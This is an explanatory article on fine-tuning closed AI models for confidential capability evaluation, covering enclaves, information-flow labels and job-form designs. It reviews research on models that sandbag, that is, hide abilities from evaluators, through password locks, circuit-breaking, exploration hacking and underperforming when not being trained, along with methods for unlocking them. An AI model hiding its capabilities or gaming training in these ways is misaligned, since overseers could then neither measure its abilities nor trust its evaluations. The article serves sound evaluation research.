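# Fine-tuning a confidential AI model for capability evaluation when owner and evaluator are kept apart

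## What is involved in fine-tuning a model the evaluator may not see?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on a small set of examples chosen for a particular task, after the model has learned general skills from a very large body of text. Companies use it to adapt a language model to their own documents or products. Organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities use it because a model may be capable of something that no prompt brings out, and a short period of training can reveal it. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance *capability elicitation*.

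An evaluator can download an open model, train it on its own machines and report a score without anyone's permission. The leading commercial models are closed, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received such a model in readable form so that it could keep a benchmark secret. The evaluator also has good reasons not to send its questions to the company whose model it is testing. The *owner*, which holds the model, and the *evaluator*, which tests it, therefore have to train the model together while hiding their materials from each other.

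### What each party protects

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty with sets. Each party has a private set P, the information it wants to keep from the other, and a required set R, the information it may demand from the other for the evaluation to go ahead. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

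P(owner) ∩ R(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and P(evaluator) ∩ R(owner) ≠ ∅

The owner and the evaluator each need something the other wants to hide. Bucknall and colleagues use "information" broadly, to include access to models and datasets as well as assurances, for example that a result is accurate. This definition suits fine-tuning well, because the evaluator needs someone to change the model's parameters according to its instructions, and evidence that this happened, but usually doesn't need to read the parameters itself.

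The owner's most valuable asset is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced at a cost of tens of millions of dollars or more. The architecture (the number, size and type of the model's layers) and the training code and methods come next. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival that learned the design would save a significant amount of money. Owners also guard their training data, sampling procedures and safeguard details. They are especially reluctant to share versions of a model without safety training, which an evaluator wants when looking for the upper limit of a dangerous ability.

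The evaluator's first priority is to protect its test questions, because if they enter a future training set, the test starts to measure memory. For this reason, OpenAI's o3 model took only the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test and never the fully held-out one. Some questions also touch on national security. Methods and metrics need protection too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position. Fine-tuning also requires protecting the evaluator's training examples, which their list does not include. These can be more sensitive than the test because a demonstration of a dangerous procedure contains the answer, while a question about it need not.

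The owner mostly needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and protecting whatever it learns. The simplest way to get that assurance is to monitor the evaluator's work, which exposes the evaluator's data. Evaluators currently reach the model through an interface that the owner runs, sometimes with extra privileges such as custom fine-tuning. The owner can see everything that passes through the interface, and the evaluator has only a promise that nobody is logging it. Since most evaluations are voluntary, an evaluator that dislikes these terms has little bargaining power.

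Bucknall and colleagues consider the objection that hiding the evaluator's methods from the owner makes it harder for the owner to help. After an audit by ARC, the group now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have made the audit more successful had it known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the owner could provide most of this benefit by giving the evaluator more access and information. But I expect the objection to carry more weight for training than for questioning, because the owner's engineers know which training settings work on their own model.

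### How training changes a model

A language model consists of weights, also called parameters, arranged in large matrices, and code that combines them with an input text to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The running example is a model with 70 billion parameters. Its shape is that of the 70-billion version of Llama 3, which has 80 layers and an internal width of 8,192 according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its open models. At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill a 140 GB file. These are the *base weights*, the owner's parameters before the evaluation's training begins. The evaluator has 2,000 demonstrations of 1,000 tokens each for training, and 500 held-out questions used only to measure the training's effect.

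Training proceeds in small steps, and each step has four parts. In the *forward pass* the program runs a batch of demonstrations through the model, and every layer produces intermediate values called activations. The program then computes the *loss*, a number for how badly the model predicted the demonstrated answer. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the usual loss is

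loss = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token the demonstrator wrote. Working backwards through the layers, the program next computes the *gradient*, the list of numbers saying how the loss would change with each parameter. Last comes the *optimiser update*, which moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With 20 demonstrations to a batch, one pass through the evaluator's data takes 100 steps.

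*Full fine-tuning* can change every parameter, and it takes far more memory than running the model. The common optimiser Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses them to set the size of each update. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter, and four for each of the two averages. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same figure. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.1 TB, before counting activations.

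A cheaper method leaves the base weights alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, freeze each original matrix W₀ and add a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the owner's model, and only A and B change after that. Together, A and B form an *adapter*. With rank 16, one matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 needs 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 adapter parameters. Four such matrices in each of 80 layers bring the total to about 84 million, or 168 MB at two bytes each. Training the adapter takes roughly 1.3 GB for its parameters, gradients and optimiser state, on top of the 140 GB of frozen weights.

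Treating all four matrices as square is a simplification, because two of them are narrower in the real Llama model. All four belong to the attention part of each layer, where the model relates tokens to one another. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters can match full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but that adapters on the attention matrices alone do worse. An evaluator who wants the best possible performance would also adapt the feed-forward matrices, making the adapter two or three times as large. The *tuned weights*, meaning the parameters after training, can be either a full 140 GB copy or the base weights plus an adapter.

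Learning from demonstrations is called *supervised fine-tuning*. In *reinforcement learning*, the evaluator supplies problems and a grader. The model produces several answers to each problem, the grader scores them, and the update makes the better answers more probable. This changes which secrets need protecting, because the grader may contain the evaluator's method. The two methods also supply different amounts of information. Thinking Machines estimate that a demonstration supplies information in proportion to its number of tokens, while a graded answer supplies about one bit. On that estimate, 2,000 problems with 32 graded answers each would supply 64,000 bits, compared with on the order of 2 million for the demonstrations in the running example. The estimate covers only the information in the scores, but the model also processes the problems themselves.

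### Enclaves, attestation and compartments

Processors need unencrypted data to compute on, so training puts the owner's weights and the evaluator's text unencrypted in the same system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) makes the same point about *inference*, the ordinary use of a model to answer a query, and adds that methods for computing on encrypted data are too immature for models of this size.

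The usual answer is an *enclave*, a hardware-protected environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Trask and colleagues explain how one works. The chip creates a new encryption key when the enclave starts, encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. It also takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads and signs the result with a key held in the hardware, producing an *attestation*. Before sending in its secrets, each party checks that the signature is valid, that the attestation is fresh, and that the fingerprints match those of the software it expects. This assumes that the hardware is sound and that the chip maker and the cloud company do not collude.

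An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so someone still has to inspect it. An enclave protects its contents from the machine's operator, but does not by itself protect two parties inside it from each other. To be protected from each other, the parties need *compartments*, which are isolated parts of the environment that each hold one party's code and secrets and communicate only through agreed channels. The difficult decisions are about what may pass through those channels.

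### Whose secret is it?

Training creates many things besides a tuned model. The sizes in the table below are for adapter training in the running example, with sizes for full fine-tuning in brackets where they differ.

| Product | Size in the example | Whose secrets it depends on | How long the work needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of demonstrations | 2 million tokens, about 8 MB of text | Evaluator | The training run |
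| Activations | About 1.3 GB per demonstration for the layer outputs alone | Both | One step |
| Gradients | 168 MB per step (140 GB) | Both | One step |
| Optimiser state, including the precise copy of the parameters | 1 GB (840 GB) | Both | The training run |
| Checkpoints, saved so that a run can restart | 1.2 GB each (980 GB) | Both | The training run |
| Logs of losses, timings and errors | Usually small | Both | Until someone has checked the run |
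| Tuned weights | 168 MB plus the base weights (140 GB) | Both | Until testing ends |
| Sampled answers | 500 answers | Both | Until someone grades them |
| Scores | A few bytes | Both | Permanently |

Only the batches can depend on the evaluator alone, but they also depend on the owner if its method of splitting text into tokens is secret. Everything computed after the first layer of the forward pass depends on both the owner's model and the evaluator's data. The logs can also reveal information about both, because the loss recorded for a single demonstration shows how well the owner's model already predicted the evaluator's text.

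*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) gives a rule for such mixtures. Every piece of data carries a label that names the parties whose information went into it and, for each party, the readers that party allows. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both, so only a reader on every party's list may see it. Each party can relax only its own restriction, so for data derived from several sources, "all the sources must agree to release the data".

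The base weights carry the label {owner: owner}, since only the owner may read them, and the demonstrations carry {evaluator: evaluator}. Under this rule, a gradient computed from both gets both restrictions. No reader appears on both lists, so neither party may read the gradient. The gradient is a *joint secret*, meaning something computed from both parties' secrets that neither may read without the other's consent. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012) builds the same requirement of joint consent into a later system of labels.

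Myers and Liskov's *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* works through a case close to this one. Bob wants a tax program to fill in his form without leaking his finances. The firm behind the program has a private database, perhaps of ways to lower a tax bill, that it does not want Bob to see. The intermediate results carry both Bob's label and the firm's, so neither can read them. The finished form also carries both labels until a small, trusted part of the program lifts the firm's restriction so that Bob can read it.

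Myers and Liskov's tax example carries over to training. In their scheme, a program may handle data that no one present may read, because a leak happens only when information leaves the system. Training can therefore mix the parties' secrets, as long as someone controls what leaves. The scheme also assumes a machine that neither party can subvert, and Myers and Liskov point out that if Bob controlled the computer, he could take the database. An enclave is an attempt to provide such a machine. Their labels do not fully address timing, and the length of a training run can reveal something about the data or the AI model.

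Consent also has to cover how much information is released. Bob could learn a good deal about the database by submitting many invented tax returns and comparing the forms. Scores also reveal more when they are more detailed. A total out of 500 conveys at most about 9 bits, while a pass or fail for each question conveys up to 500 bits. The adapter file holds more than a billion bits. So the parties need a *release rule*, which sets out what may leave the enclave, in what form and in what quantity.

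### Why training leaves a lasting joint secret

Inference also creates joint secrets, because the activations and the answer depend on both the owner's model and the evaluator's question. But inference doesn't change the weights, so the owner's base weights still contain nothing of the evaluator's. If nobody logs the exchange, the program overwrites the activations as it reuses memory, and anything left over becomes unreadable once the enclave stops and the chip destroys its key.

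Training, by contrast, is meant to make a change that persists. Each update stays in the parameters and shapes the next one, and the tuned weights must be kept at least until the model has answered all 500 questions. These weights can't be cleanly divided into the owner's part, the base weights, and the evaluator's part, the adapter, because the program computed every update to the adapter by running the evaluator's text through the owner's model. The adapter by itself is therefore a joint secret. Merging it into the base weights doesn't remove the problem. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting the adapter's product BA from the merged matrix recovers the base matrix W₀, so anyone who holds both the merged copy and the adapter can compute the base weights.

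Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, apply labels to fine-tuning. Because large models can memorise training text and reproduce it, they conclude that a fine-tuned model is safe only for people with access to the whole training set. Giving it to anyone else amounts to declassifying the data. Their starting model is public, so the tuned model has only the data's restrictions. Here the starting model is also secret, so the tuned weights have the owner's restriction as well. The adapter's size does not rule out memorisation, since at 168 MB it is about twenty times as large as the text of the 2,000 demonstrations.

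Tuned weights also differ from a leaked transcript in that whoever holds them can keep querying them. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) deals with a similar case, in which an organisation trains a model on someone else's sensitive data in a controlled environment and the model must pass a review before it leaves. The paper points out that an attacker with the weights can run any number of queries and inspect the model itself, so the assessment has to rest on evidence gathered before release. A capability evaluation has one advantage over that case, because the evaluator wants a measurement and the tuned weights never need to leave the controlled environment.

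### Three ways to arrange the work

In *owner-run training*, the owner's staff train the model on data that the evaluator supplies and that they can see. In terms of labels, the evaluator adds the owner to the readers of its 2,000 demonstrations. The base weights and training code stay where they are. The 500 test questions can stay secret only if the testing happens somewhere the owner cannot observe. The custom fine-tuning that some evaluators already get through an owner's interface comes close to this arrangement, since the data pass through the owner's systems.

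In *sealed training*, a training program that both parties have approved runs inside the enclave, and neither party's staff can see the other's inputs until the release rule lets something out. Both parties can read the program itself, which is a drawback if it reveals the owner's architecture or the evaluator's method. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a similar division in an early trial of inference, where the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic ran an evaluation in an enclave built by the nonprofit OpenMined. The set-up hid the institute's biology questions from Anthropic and Anthropic's weights from the institute, but Anthropic could read the evaluation code. The model was GPT-2 and the questions came from a public dataset, so the trial put no real secrets at risk.

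In *evaluator-written training*, the evaluator supplies its own training code, which runs in a confined environment alongside the owner's model. The evaluator can then try unusual methods and keep them private, but the owner has to let code it may not have read run on a valuable model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort evaluations by the access they need. They define "de facto white-box" access as the ability to run arbitrary processes on a model without copying its parameters. With the fewest restrictions, evaluator-written training would give the evaluator this kind of access. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires less, and they place it a few steps short of full access.

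Only owner-run training has a counterpart in current practice; sealed and evaluator-written training remain proposals. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explicitly leave fine-tuning out of their design, and the most advanced public pilot, a 2026 test of a Gemini model on secret questions, covered only inference.

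## What does fine-tuning reveal that prompting misses?

Jointly fine-tuning a model while keeping its owner and evaluator apart would take both parties a good deal of work, so it is worth doing only if it brings out abilities that prompting does not. Researchers cannot test this on an ordinary model, because nobody knows how well it could do at its best. They therefore build models with a hidden ability whose level they know, and measure how much of it each method recovers.

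### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) introduced this kind of test. In the paper's terms, a model *exhibits* an ability if it gives good answers under the prompt in use. It *possesses* the ability if it would give good answers under some reasonable prompt, one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating French words could tell the model to act as a professional translator, but could not include a French–English dictionary. An ability is hidden from an evaluator who does not know the prompt that would bring it out.

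A *password-locked model* has a hidden ability by design. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model on two kinds of examples:

- question alone → an answer from a weak model
- password + question + password → an answer from a strong model

The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples included a wrong password, so that only the right one would work. The finished model performs like the weak model until someone types the password, and the evaluator has to recover the strong performance without it.

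The locked models had 7 billion parameters, and on most tasks they imitated a model with 1 billion. The tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration, repeated hundreds of times, often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information.

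Training on 512 demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the model's abilities in the other subjects, even when each had its own password. An evaluator could therefore train on harmless problems and keep the sensitive ones for the test, though a later audit found that this doesn't always work.

Poor demonstrations limited how well the trained models performed, and adding more data did not remove this limit. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the trained models outperformed Llama 7B but often fell far below what they could do with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens any evaluation whose demonstrations come from a company's previous model.

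Reinforcement learning without demonstrations, using a grader that marked each answer right or wrong, recovered most of the hidden ability in code and bug explanation. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model and rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. When the locked model imitated random text, there were no correct answers to reinforce.

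One reason for caution about the low counts is that the locks were also installed by fine-tuning, which tends to make shallow changes that are easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with toy models of 18 million parameters. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it afterwards. That is still a small number of demonstrations, but nobody has run the same comparison on a large language model.

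### Other ways of suppressing an ability

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and co-authors, compared prompting, fine-tuning and *activation steering*, which changes the numbers passing between a model's layers while it runs. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning did so on coding tasks, and steering failed. The benchmark also included harder models that added *circuit-breaking* to the password lock. Circuit-breaking trains a model to divert its internal activations away from useful states whenever a forbidden topic comes up.

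Developers may suppress a model's abilities to make it safer. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, and an evaluator may want to know whether that knowledge is gone. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and tested 65 resulting models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge with dangerous uses. They ran eleven attacks on each model, five that searched for better prompts and six that altered the weights or activations.

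The original model scored 70%, and unlearning by circuit-breaking lowered its score to 26%, close to guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score to 28%, and the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) on 60 models.

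Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo the leading unlearning methods within 16 steps, although they also list runs of 25 and 50 steps. In one setting, a single step on 64 extracts from biology papers without hazardous content raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Only one method resisted most of the fine-tuning, and it had left the model barely able to write fluently.

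These results make a strong case against relying on prompts, because an evaluator that could only prompt the circuit-broken model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But when Le and colleagues added circuit-breaking to a password-locked model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores. The two experiments used different models, training data and starting points, and neither shows which difference mattered. So a failed attempt at fine-tuning is not good evidence that an ability is absent.

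### An audit with the answers withheld

In the experiments above, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which ones were sandbagging (concealing an ability during a test) and on which tasks.

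Two of the five were sandbaggers, both built from Llama 3.3 70B, the same size as the running example. One, called Cedar, imitated an 8-billion-parameter model on nearly everything. The other, Oak, underperformed only on computer-security puzzles that it attempted with software tools. Its "password" was a two-space indent in the tool descriptions, and the usual four spaces suppressed the ability. Two of the three honest models were given odd habits to attract false suspicion. One used double negatives and the other switched languages. The third was a plain copy of Llama 3.1 8B, padded with layers that did nothing to make it look larger.

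The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and examined activations, and it classified one model out of five correctly. It wrote in its report that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It then had another 80 person-hours with fine-tuning allowed. It took one correct solution per task, written by the stronger Claude Opus 4, trained the model on it many times, and kept the version with the largest gain. Cedar's scores jumped on every task the team trained it on, and the team changed its verdict.

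The final tally was still only two out of five. The team ran out of time to train on the security puzzles, and training Oak on other tasks did not change its security score. The team therefore wrongly cleared Oak, which it had suspected correctly before. Later analysis showed that one demonstration of a security puzzle would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked in earlier studies, raised no scores.

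Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. This helps capability evaluators, who need to find out what a model can do but not why an earlier score was low. However, their sample was small, and a model trained to imitate a weaker one may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags without having been trained to.

### Can the evaluator leave the weights alone?

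If changing activations worked as well as changing weights, the parties could avoid training altogether. Le and colleagues argue that it can, for one class of models. Steering usually means adding a fixed vector to an activation. Their method, *reference-grafting*, sets one component of the activation to a chosen value:

h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

Here h is the activation at some layer, a list of thousands of numbers. The unit vector v points from the model's average activation when it underperforms towards its average when it answers honestly. The product h·v is how far h extends in that direction. The formula replaces that amount with t\*, the average amount in the honest runs.

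The lock has a threshold, which explains why weaker forms of steering fail. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the component was at −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the component had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +30, and then rose sharply. Setting the component to zero moves it only 29% of the way, so this recovered little accuracy.

Grafting at five layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on school science questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Grafting also recovered 94% and 99% on two locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% on a third. Results for writing code were good on three models specialised in code but poor (39%) on a general one.

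Grafting requires a program to read activations from about a third of the way up the model to the top, in matched pairs of honest and underperforming runs. Le and colleagues normally used about 40 pairs, though two to five were enough to find the direction. The program must then try out layers to find the best five, and overwrite the activation at those layers for every token. In the running example, the readings from 40 pairs would come to about 70 MB. The finished edit would be five vectors and five target values, totaling about 82 KB, about 2,000 times smaller than the adapter.

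Grafting therefore needs no gradients and leaves no tuned weights to destroy. But the owner would still have to let a program read and rewrite its model's activations during every answer, and the activations it reads are joint secrets, just as gradients are. If both parties approved a fixed grafting program and kept its readings inside the enclave, the remaining joint secret would at least be small.

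A harder problem is that grafting needs examples of the model being honest. In the password-lock experiments, these came from using the password, which a real evaluator doesn't have. A version that didn't use the password recovered only about 28%. Honest examples from a harmless task can work, since a direction found on school science also unlocked hazardous biology. But they have to come from a model with the same kind of lock. A direction found by telling a model to answer wrongly recovered almost nothing from a model fine-tuned to do so. Grafting also failed against circuit-breaking, as did everything else Le and colleagues tried.

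*Noise injection* needs even less information. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) add random numbers to a model's weights and test it again. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it can also disrupt whatever is suppressing an ability. The evaluator needs permission to change the weights but doesn't have to see their values or supply training data. Tice and colleagues tried 100 noise strengths, with five random draws at each, and compared the best score with the score before any noise.

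In their most lifelike case, Mistral Large read a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It scored 66.6% on 30 problems, and two of the noisy copies scored 100%. Later tests were much less encouraging. Taylor and colleagues found that noise improved performance by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% where it was not, a difference too small to rely on. Le and colleagues found that noise recovered between 0% and 3% of the gap on each of their eleven models. Noise is easy to arrange across compartments and could serve as an extra check, but it's a poor substitute for training.

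### When does a low score mean a weak model?

A high score after training shows that the tuned model can do the task, but a low score is harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives three conditions under which a developer can treat the score after training as an upper limit. First, a model that would underperform on the test must also underperform on the training tasks. Second, underperforming there must raise its loss or lower its reward. Third, the training must then remove the behaviour on the test as well as on the training tasks.

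Oak did not meet the requirement about training tasks. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test set, training won't correct the underperformance. This creates a conflict for an evaluator that wants to keep its test secret. Training examples that differ more from the test questions reveal less about the test, but they also make a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

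Training on demonstrations penalises underperformance only if the demonstrations are better than the model's current performance. People may be unable to write such demonstrations once a model exceeds them at a task. Even a model that is weaker than people at a task may do best with methods no person would use. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training the agents to imitate the experts might make them worse. Taylor and colleagues add that models trained to reason at length have their own style of reasoning, which another model's demonstrations could disrupt.

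Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it requires a grader that can recognise a good answer and a model that occasionally produces one. A weak starting model may be unable to do so, as in the mathematics experiment. A capable model might also deliberately avoid the approach that training would reward, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose approaches and check that the model follows them, and could write demonstrations where its performance looks suspiciously poor. In the confidential setting, the release rule would have to let someone see the model's answers to do this.

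A model might also perform well whenever it detects training and underperform otherwise. Taylor and colleagues treat this as an open problem. Experiments on password-locked models cannot resolve it, because these models follow a fixed rule and do not adapt to attempts to unlock them.

### Separating a revealed ability from a taught one

Training can also mislead in the other direction, by teaching the model something it could not do before. The password raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. The lock accounts for 13 of those points, and the other 22 or so came from something else that training did. In tic-tac-toe, training on one demonstration took most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same moves and a model could win by repeating the game it had seen.

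The purpose of the evaluation determines whether it matters that fine-tuning may have taught the model an ability rather than revealed it. If the worry is that someone will steal the weights or fine-tune the model through an interface, abilities that are easy to teach count too, which is why OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned its open gpt-oss models. If users can only send prompts, the evaluator needs to know which abilities the model had before fine-tuning. No single test cleanly separates taught abilities from existing ones, but several controls narrow the possibilities.

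The easiest control is to put the same demonstrations in the untrained model's prompt. If this raises its score as much as training does, then training has revealed nothing that prompting missed. The test questions should also differ enough from the demonstrations that copying cannot help, which would have ruled out the tic-tac-toe result.

A comparison model shows how much the same training improves a model that isn't hiding any ability. Taylor and colleagues used an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B as their comparison model, and training on one demonstration raised its score on some reasoning tasks by 10 points. A 10-point gain in the model under test would therefore be weak evidence that it had been hiding ability. The comparison is imperfect because a larger model may learn faster from the same example. An earlier version of the owner's model would be a closer match, but the owner would have to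 bring it into the enclave as well.

Training data that lacks the answers is an even better control. The single training step on non-hazardous biology papers could hardly have taught a model dozens of facts about dangerous biology, so the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Greenblatt and colleagues ran a similar check by training locked models on the weak model's own answers. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, which gives an idea of how much training can unlock a model without showing it anything useful.

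The evaluator can also vary the amount of fine-tuning data. A score that jumps after one or two demonstrations and then levels off suggests a hidden ability, while a steady climb over thousands looks more like learning. This is only a rough guide, since on MMLU an ability known to be locked took hundreds of examples to recover. The evaluator can check that the whole arrangement is able to reveal a hidden ability by trying it on a model with a planted ability of known size.

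### What each method needs from the compartments

The table gives the quantities that the experiments used. A *graded answer* is one answer that a person or program has to mark.

| Method and source | What the evaluator supplies | Training steps | Runs and graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, Greenblatt and colleagues | 1 to 512 demonstrations | 256 to 1,024 passes over one demonstration, or 1 to 4 passes over 512 | 3 random seeds, with a graded test at each of 3 possible stopping points |
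| Supervised fine-tuning, Taylor and colleagues | 1 demonstration per task | Many passes, keeping the best | 1 run per task, with repeated graded tests |
| Reversing unlearning, Che and colleagues | 64 texts, or 400 in some runs | 1 to 16, or 25 to 50 in some runs | 9 settings per model, with a graded test after each |
| Reinforcement learning, Greenblatt and colleagues | Problems and a grader | 12 or 50 rounds | About 26,000 or 32,000 graded answers per run |
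| Reference-grafting, Le and colleagues | 2 to 40 pairs of honest and underperforming runs | None | A search for 5 layers, then one graded test |
| Noise injection, Tice and colleagues | Test questions only | None | 500 noisy copies, each taking the whole test |

Supervised fine-tuning needs very little data. Most of these experiments undid a lock with far fewer than the 2,000 demonstrations in the running example, so the evaluator might expose only a handful. Computation falls by less, because a thousand passes over one 1,000-token demonstration process a million tokens, half as many as a single pass over all 2,000. That much repetition will probably also make the tuned weights memorise the demonstration, so they need protection even when the dataset is tiny.

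The number of runs matters more than the length of each one. Suppose the evaluator trains the model under test and a comparison model, on good demonstrations and on deliberately weak ones, with three amounts of data and three random seeds. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 runs. If both models are the size of the running example, the runs will produce 36 adapters totalling about 6 GB, all of them joint secrets. Greenblatt and colleagues needed about one hour on a single H100 processor for each supervised run with a 7-billion-parameter model. A model ten times larger needs roughly ten times the arithmetic, which suggests about 360 processor-hours for the set, not counting most of the testing. The compartments therefore have to support a series of experiments, each starting from a fresh copy of the base weights.

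Several of these studies also used test scores to decide when to stop training. Picking the best of many versions this way makes even an honest model look better than it is. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the version with a third set of questions and using the 500 held-out questions only once per run. If the program makes the choice inside the enclave, the intermediate scores need not leave it. The 36 final totals, at 9 bits each, would then carry at most about 324 bits.

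Reinforcement learning makes it harder to keep the owner and evaluator apart. Each of the 32,000 answers from the owner's model has to reach the evaluator's grader, and each mark has to return before the next update. If the grader runs in the evaluator's compartment, that compartment receives a large sample of the model's output, and the release rule has to cover that traffic. Noise injection doesn't require this exchange during training, but 500 copies answering 500 questions each would still produce 250,000 answers to grade.

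## How can the evaluator's training instructions reach the model?

To train a closed model, the evaluator has to send instructions as well as data. The instructions cover which examples to use, how large each update should be, when to stop and, in reinforcement learning, how good each answer was. They can enter the owner's compartment in three forms. A *job form* is an encrypted dataset with a few settings attached. *Remote training commands* let the evaluator run its own training loop and send the compartment each calculation that needs the weights. With *confined code*, the evaluator's program runs inside the compartment with the weights.

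| Elicitation method | Job form | Remote commands | Confined code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, including reversal of unlearning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer per problem | If the form accepts a grader | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with tools or several turns | Not on the forms described below | Yes | Yes |
| The evaluator's own loss function | No | If it uses only the model's output probabilities | Yes |
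| Noise injection | If the form has a setting for it | With one extra command | Yes |
| Reference-grafting | No | With extra commands to read and set activations | Yes |

The wider routes also require the owner to reveal more about its model, and they give both parties' secrets more ways to escape.

### A fixed job form

Companies already sell fine-tuning through job forms, but without the encryption. OpenAI let customers apply reinforcement learning to its closed model o4-mini through such a form. According to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, customers had a limited but fairly general choice of graders, and each task had to be a single exchange. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide tells customers to check beforehand that the available graders can mark their task. In May 2026 OpenAI stopped taking fine-tuning jobs from organisations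 that had never run one, and in July it stopped taking them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days.

In a confidential version, the evaluator would encrypt its 2,000 demonstrations so that only an enclave with the expected attestation could open them. The evaluator would then fill in the adapter's rank, the learning rate (which controls the size of each update), the number of steps and a random seed. The approved program would check that each setting was within an agreed range, train the adapter and return a *handle*, a reference to the tuned weights that contains none of them. The evaluator would use the handle to request the test.

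The owner would reveal very little. Its program can split the text into tokens, so even the tokeniser, the software that does this, can stay secret. The form needs to state only the permitted ranges and the longest example allowed. The learning rate is hard to set because the right value depends on the model. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* recommends a rate for adapters that is 32 times higher than for full fine-tuning on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and 128 times higher on one with 70 billion. An evaluator that doesn't know the model's size can't apply that rule. The owner could supply a default, but a badly chosen one would lower the score, and the owner may prefer a low score. The form should therefore let the evaluator try several rates.

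A job's running time can reveal information that the form hides. Training an adapter takes roughly four arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations for one pass over the evaluator's 2 million tokens. Eight processors that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about three minutes. An evaluator that knows the hardware and times the job can estimate the model's parameter count, and an owner that watches the machines can estimate the size of the dataset. Releasing every result at a fixed time hides the running time from the evaluator. Hiding it from the owner would also require the machines to do dummy work until that time.

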